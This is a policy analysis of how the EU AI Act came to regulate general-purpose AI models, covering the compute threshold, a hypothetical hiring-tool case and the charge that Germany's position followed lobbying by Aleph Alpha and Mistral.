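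The argument about small developers deserves more weight. The trade association DigitalEurope asked lawmakers not to regulate new European companies "out of existence before they get a chance to scale", as quoted in ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, feared Europe would become a mere consumer of AI. It asked the Parliament to ensure that open-source researchers could reasonably comply with the Act.

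Hacker found the cost argument weak. He cited a study by the think tank The Future Society that put the cost of developing a high-end model at about €60 million and the cost of complying with the Parliament's rules at about 1 percent of that, or roughly €600,000. He said Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford this, and that any company that wanted to compete at the highest level had to follow the rules that applied there.

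His figure applies to models trained with at least 10^24 operations. A university group or start-up that trains a model for €1 million would pay more than €10,000 if the paperwork and testing cost about the same for every model. The objection is therefore a good reason for lighter duties on small developers, but not for exempting the largest ones. The joint paper had rejected the tiers that would have separated the two groups.

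### The final rules and the computing threshold

In late November the Commission offered a compromise that avoided the term "foundation model" and required makers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. Fortune (2023) called this "weak sauce" compared with the Parliament's demands. The final law has two levels.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It also has to tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is in the systemic-risk tier.

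In that tier, providers must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it fail, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They have to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Hacker, who expected roughly this outcome the day before the deal, thought the general duties were too weak. He said that models below the top tier could also help with malware or weapons, and that their developers should have to take precautions.

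The law presumes that a model belongs to the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning basic calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers can estimate the number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs

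6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

That is about a twelfth of the threshold. The same model would have to learn from almost 24 trillion tokens to reach it.

According to Hacker, the Spanish presidency had originally planned a threshold of 10^26, which would probably have missed GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. He preferred 10^24. Franziska Brantner of the economy ministry told the Bundestag's digital committee that the government understood the rules would cover both models at 10^25.

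Parsa Marvi of the SPD pointed out in the same meeting that the trend was towards smaller models, and asked whether user numbers might be a better measure. Brantner answered that user numbers could count as well. The final law lets the Commission place a model in the upper tier on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users. A provider can also argue that its model does not belong there despite passing the threshold. This meets part of Bitkom's objection about size.

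### A hiring tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a ten-person company in Leipzig sells software that ranks job applicants. The software runs on the 70-billion-parameter model from the calculation above, which the company licenses from a large developer. The model tends to mark applicants down for career breaks, which mostly hurts mothers.

The Leipzig company has much the same duties under all three texts, because hiring is a high-risk use. It has to assess the risks of its tool, check the data it uses, document how the tool works, test its accuracy and make sure a person can overrule the ranking. The texts differ in the duties they place on the model's developer.

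| | Parliament's text | Joint paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Technical documentation and instructions for companies using the model; entry in an EU database | A public model card | Technical documentation for the AI Office; information for companies using the model; public summary of training content |
| Tests | Performance, safety and foreseeable risks, with independent experts; possible bias in the data | No fixed tests; developers' best practice sets the standard | No fixed tests for this model; evaluations and adversarial tests in the systemic-risk tier |
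| Duty to reduce bias in the model | Yes, as part of reducing foreseeable risks | None | None for this model; in the systemic-risk tier, only if the bias amounts to a systemic risk |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the Parliament's text, the developer should have looked for the problem and tried to reduce it before releasing the model. Under the joint paper, the Leipzig company might have read about the problem on the model card, if the developer had studied it. The final Act gives the company a right to useful information, but the company still has to solve the problem itself. It could remove dates from the CVs, adjust the model or find another supplier.

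For a mid-sized model, the law ended up close to the Parliament's position on information and penalties, and close to the joint paper's position on who repairs the fault. The same could be true for a larger model, because unfair rankings in one small company's software are hardly a systemic risk, although the same bias in thousands of hiring tools might be.

Adjusting the model would not normally make the Leipzig company a model provider with duties of its own. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes a provider if its changes take more than roughly a third of the computation used to train the original model. Here that would be 2.8 × 10^23 operations, far more than a company with ten employees is likely to need.

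### Who prevailed in December 2023

German politicians disagreed about whether the joint paper had succeeded. Brandl believed that little of it had survived. Brantner told the committee that the government had only wanted codes of practice to govern the smaller foundation models, and had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the law. She said the negotiators had chosen exactly this approach for models without systemic risk. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry claimed a more modest success, saying the initiative had left one area less regulated than the Parliament had intended.

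Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat, called the deal the "worst of both worlds", complaining that it allowed some biometric surveillance and buried foundation models in bureaucracy. He also asked whether developers would have to hand over trade secrets such as their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Brantner denied that the rules were excessive and said that, as far as the government understood, the provision concerned copyright, not the models' secrets. None of them had the complete text yet.

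Bitkom (2023) called the deal a political "Schaufenster-Erfolg", a success for show. Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, welcomed the codes of practice in principle but said they covered only a small part of the requirements, while the law fixed the rest. The law would now regulate general-purpose models as a technology, whatever their use. Hacker, who favoured binding rules, had also concluded that the three governments' opposition had failed.

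Brantner's account does not fit the joint paper well, since the paper asked for self-regulation for all foundation models and rejected two tiers. The law instead regulates models, with binding duties and fines, so Brandl and Bitkom were right about the principle. Meyer-Cabri was right about the practical result for smaller developers, who escaped the duties to assess and reduce risks that the Parliament had proposed. If the aim was to protect young European companies, Germany got much of what it wanted, largely through the tiers it had opposed.

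### The rules in late 2026

Shortly before the duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect in August 2025, more than 45 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone them and the high-risk rules by two years, PYMNTS reported. The model duties began on schedule, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk tier and covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over a model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law. This answers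 the objection about Twitter, because a company that leaves the code still has the same legal duties.

Enforcement has started slowly. Under the Act, the Commission could fine model developers only from August 2026, a year after their duties began. The member states supervise most uses of AI, and Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities. For a while, companies like the one in Leipzig did not officially know who would supervise them.

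Their high-risk duties have not begun either. The Digital Omnibus postponed them after companies and politicians argued that the Act made Europe less competitive, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, condemned the amendments in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for reopening central parts of the Act before they had started to apply. It also criticized weaker transparency for providers who decide that their system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's list. These providers still have to register, but disclose less. Wachter had warned in 2023 that companies would use such exceptions to avoid the rules. A tool that builds profiles of applicants cannot use this exception, but a simpler one might. Anyone who prefers to regulate uses has reason to worry, because such rules work only if companies classify their products honestly.

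Concern about the models themselves has grown. In spring 2026 the Parliament invited Anthropic, an American developer, to a hearing on its Mythos model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Such a hearing would make little sense if all the risk lay in the model's applications. The invitation shows political concern, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. Better evidence would come from the evaluations and incident reports that developers in the systemic-risk tier must now give the AI Office. The joint paper would not have required developers to produce them.

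## The charge that Germany yielded to industry lobbying

The joint paper would have spared model developers most of the duties the Parliament wanted, and some critics believed the developers were behind it. LobbyControl in Germany, the Observatoire des Multinationales in France and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) in Brussels, which all monitor lobbying, made the fullest case on 12 March 2024, the day before the Parliament's final vote on the AI Act. In their press release, Felix Duffy of LobbyControl said the German government had "willingly opened its doors" to Aleph Alpha, and that this privileged access "led to a watering down of the rules". The groups had good evidence of the access but much less that it had changed German policy.

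### Twelve meetings and a cabinet retreat

In the investigation behind the press release, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It named Scholz, Habeck and Wissing among those the company met, but did not say how many of the meetings were with Wissing. In August the government also invited Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg, where he met all the ministers.

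Two meetings a month is a lot for a company that had raised only €28 million by that May. But the groups did not report how often the same ministers saw other companies, researchers or campaigners, so it is hard to tell how unusual this was. They had such figures for Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. A similar count for Berlin would have made the charge against Germany much stronger.

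There may also have been more contact than the twelve meetings. When members of the Bundestag ask about lobbying, the federal government limits its answers to top-level officials, and in 2023 it said that collecting more would be an unreasonable burden. A count of ministers and state secretaries leaves out the department heads and desk officers who usually draft a government's position. According to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), Aleph Alpha first joined the Bundestag's register of lobbyists on 17 August, about halfway through the six months.

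Ministers had their own reasons to be seen with Aleph Alpha. In an internal memo of April 2023, the economy ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the media were covering the subject so widely. Some of the invitations may therefore have owed more to the ministers' wish for publicity than to pressure from the company, though the company still got to make its case.

### What Aleph Alpha asked for

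LobbyControl obtained some of Aleph Alpha's lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary, the company insisted that the law should regulate the application of AI models, not the models themselves, and the German government took up this point. Corporate Europe Observatory did not quote the papers or explain how LobbyControl had obtained them. By contrast, it published in full position papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta, which it had obtained from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests.

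Aleph Alpha's own arguments are on record in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, a written statement for a Bundestag hearing on 24 May 2023, before the meetings that the groups counted. Andrulis attacked the Parliament's Article 28b almost line by line. He asked how a small company could show that it had found and reduced the foreseeable risks to everything from people's health to democracy. He said it would need to have or buy expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection, health and safety, at a cost nobody could predict. He had similar objections to extensive technical documentation, tests involving independent experts and a public summary of copyrighted training data.

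The joint paper contained none of the duties he disliked most. Andrulis also wanted copyright, data protection and climate protection kept out of AI law altogether. (Two years later his company was willing to sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice, along with the one on transparency but not the one on systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*.)

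The match is weaker on other points. In his statement, Andrulis did not ask for self-regulation or codes of conduct, and he did not say that the law should cover only uses. He accepted that companies using generative AI in high-risk fields needed to understand the provider's methods, and wanted them to be able to run essential functions on their own infrastructure. His position would have suited Aleph Alpha, which sold its systems to companies and authorities that wanted to stay independent. But it also resembles the joint paper's concern for transparency along the value chain, which many people with no stake in Aleph Alpha shared.

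Others besides Aleph Alpha also used the slogan about applications. According to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Wissing used almost the same words that November. OpenAI had made the argument before it released ChatGPT, and the Commission's 2021 draft had followed the same principle. Because the idea had so many possible sources, the wording alone cannot show where Wissing or the government got it.

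### Mistral and the letters from industry

The central figure on the French side was Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022 he said at a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from America. A year later he was Mistral's main lobbyist, arguing that the Act's rules for foundation models would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. He has since told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that he co-founded the company, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government.

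Mistral and another start-up, Dust, were also guests at a dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had made a point and that "the highest instance of the state" had announced something based on it a week later. This is the closest any participant came to describing actual influence on a government, but Polu did not say in that remark which announcement he meant, and he was talking about the French government. An unnamed source told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany had increasingly supported the French position. If so, lobbying in Paris may have affected German policy more than Aleph Alpha's meetings did.

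In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment, which weakened its claim to be a European alternative to the American companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work", so they overlapped with Mistral's lobbying on the Act, according to Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. Their request concerned the two companies, not Wissing or the German government.

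O had also helped start the industry letter of June 2023, *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission*. More than 150 people signed it, including Mistral's three founders, the heads of Siemens and Deutsche Telekom, and Yann LeCun of Meta, but nobody signed for Aleph Alpha. The signatories warned that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their money, a warning that became Wissing's main argument that autumn. They wanted the law to state only general principles and a body of experts to fill in the details in dialogue with business.

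Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, responded that "the aggressive lobby of a few" was hijacking other serious companies, as Krempl and Hahn reported in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*. He said the Parliament's draft required transparency and "nothing else", but Article 28b also required developers to reduce risks. Not everyone who signed wanted foundation models left unregulated. One signatory, the law professor Philipp Hacker, argued for binding rules on them that December.

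By November the companies' interests had diverged. Microsoft wanted rules for the most capable models only, while Google wanted the negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced models. In a statement on 30 November, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2023) supported the joint paper's focus on uses and opposed tiers based on computing power, but it also wanted the law to set minimum duties for model developers. Many of its members were small companies building on other people's models, and they shared the worry about liability that the scientists' letter had raised.

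The association's statement is awkward for both sides. It shows that the three governments had support well beyond Aleph Alpha and Mistral. But on the question that divided developers and their customers, the joint paper was closer to the developers' position, because it let them set the standard for their own model cards. A government that wanted to help smaller businesses in general would have had good reason to ask more of developers.

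### Wissing's views before the summer of 2023

Wissing opposed strict AI rules months before the meetings that the lobbying groups counted. The Portugal News (2023) reported on 11 January that he was against excessive restrictions on AI. In *WISSING-Interview*, published on a liberal party website around the time Italy banned ChatGPT that spring, he said that regulation must not go too far and that Europe needed its own AI applications on a trustworthy legal basis. Aleph Alpha's meetings between June and November cannot have caused views he already held in January, though he may have talked to the company earlier.

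However, Wissing had just visited OpenAI. The Bundesregierung's *Zum Textgenerator ChatGPT des Unternehmens Open AI*, a March 2023 reply to questions from the AfD, briefly describes the visit. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and his staff presented ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E 2. They confirmed that they were working on watermarks to identify generated text, and Altman said that training was very expensive. The account does not mention regulation, but the AfD had asked about data, so regulation could still have come up. The January statement counts against the idea that Aleph Alpha changed Wissing's mind that summer, but it does not rule out industry influence.

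Wissing's party, the FDP, generally prefers light regulation of business, which is a simpler explanation for his position than lobbying. A liberal minister could oppose overregulation without being persuaded by a start-up from Heidelberg. Party explains Buschmann's position well too, but not that of Habeck, a Green, whose meeting with his French and Italian colleagues led to the joint paper. Habeck's ministry was responsible for industry, and he said in Rome that Europe's competitiveness depended crucially on developing AI in Europe. He could have believed this without any lobbying, but the charge of undue influence is harder to dismiss in his case than in Wissing's.

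In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Vranken thought Habeck sounded "like a tech spokesperson" when he called for an innovation-friendly regulation of AI "including general purpose AI" after the meeting. Technology industry representatives had another opportunity to press their case by attending that meeting. But Habeck accepted that the law should cover general-purpose AI, so his statement is weak evidence that he was repeating a demand to leave the models unregulated.

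It is also unclear how far Germany's position moved. The Council text of December 2022, which Germany had supported, applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems, but left the difficult details to the Commission and did not deal separately with models. The joint paper rejected binding norms for models but still allowed rules for systems, so it was not clearly a reversal. It may have been the government's first detailed position on models.

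### A ministry more stubborn than its industry

Aleph Alpha had publicly accepted the December deal before Wissing's ministry resisted it in January. On 12 December, four days after the negotiators finished, Aleph Alpha (2023) said it "moderately welcomes" the compromise because late changes seemed likely to prevent overregulation in some areas. It still called the requirements demanding, worried about undefined legal terms, and withheld final judgement until it had the text. Andrulis sounded less content on 24 January, saying the Act risked diverting founders' energy from innovation to compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024).

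Two days later the KI Bundesverband, which represented about 450 AI companies, warned against letting the Act fail. It called rejection "risky" and preferred to have the text clarified and corrected after adoption. If Wissing had simply been carrying out the industry's wishes, he would have given way then, but he did so only after the Chancellery intervened. His party's opposition to the compromise explains the delay better than deference to industry does.

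The January episode does not settle what happened in November, because a minister can adopt a company's argument and keep making it after the company stops. The association also had to weigh the interests of hundreds of members, while Aleph Alpha could lobby for itself.

Aleph Alpha also did not get everything it had asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was then the only system above the threshold for the stricter duties, which was a considerable relief for smaller developers. But the law did regulate models, and Aleph Alpha had insisted in its papers that it should not.

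Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation and press release included no reply to the charge by Wissing, the government or Aleph Alpha. But it quoted Andrulis as saying that the current version was fine and that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line". In MLex's *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*, he called earlier drafts "much worse". These remarks confirm that the final text suited him better, but he did not say whose work had improved it. In its December statement, Aleph Alpha maintained that it had always advocated moderate regulation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the lobby papers unless "moderate" meant no rules for models.

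### What the files could settle

Companies are entitled to try to persuade ministers, and ministers may conclude that they are right. Capture would mean that officials put a company's interests ahead of the public's, for instance by adopting its demands without checking them or against their own experts' advice. Persuasion and capture can both begin with a meeting and end with the government using wording similar to the company's, so distinguishing them requires evidence of what happened inside the ministries in between.

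Dated drafts of Germany's position would help most in testing the charge. If a German draft from May 2023 already left foundation models to codes of conduct, the later meetings could not have produced that policy. If officials recommended binding duties in September and a minister removed them without giving a reason after meeting Andrulis, Duffy's charge would be much more convincing. Notes of the twelve meetings could show what the company requested and what ministers refused. The ministries' files should also show whether anyone asked independent researchers to check the claims about costs.

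No such files on the 2023 meetings appear to have become public. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) covers Aleph Alpha's current lobbying but does not supply the missing information about 2023. In it, the company lists four legislative projects, including the German law that implements the AI Act, and says that it lobbies through individual conversations, events and occasional written statements. Paris and Rome may also hold drafts of the joint paper, since three governments agreed on it, and the papers from Google and Microsoft became public only because someone asked for them in Stockholm.
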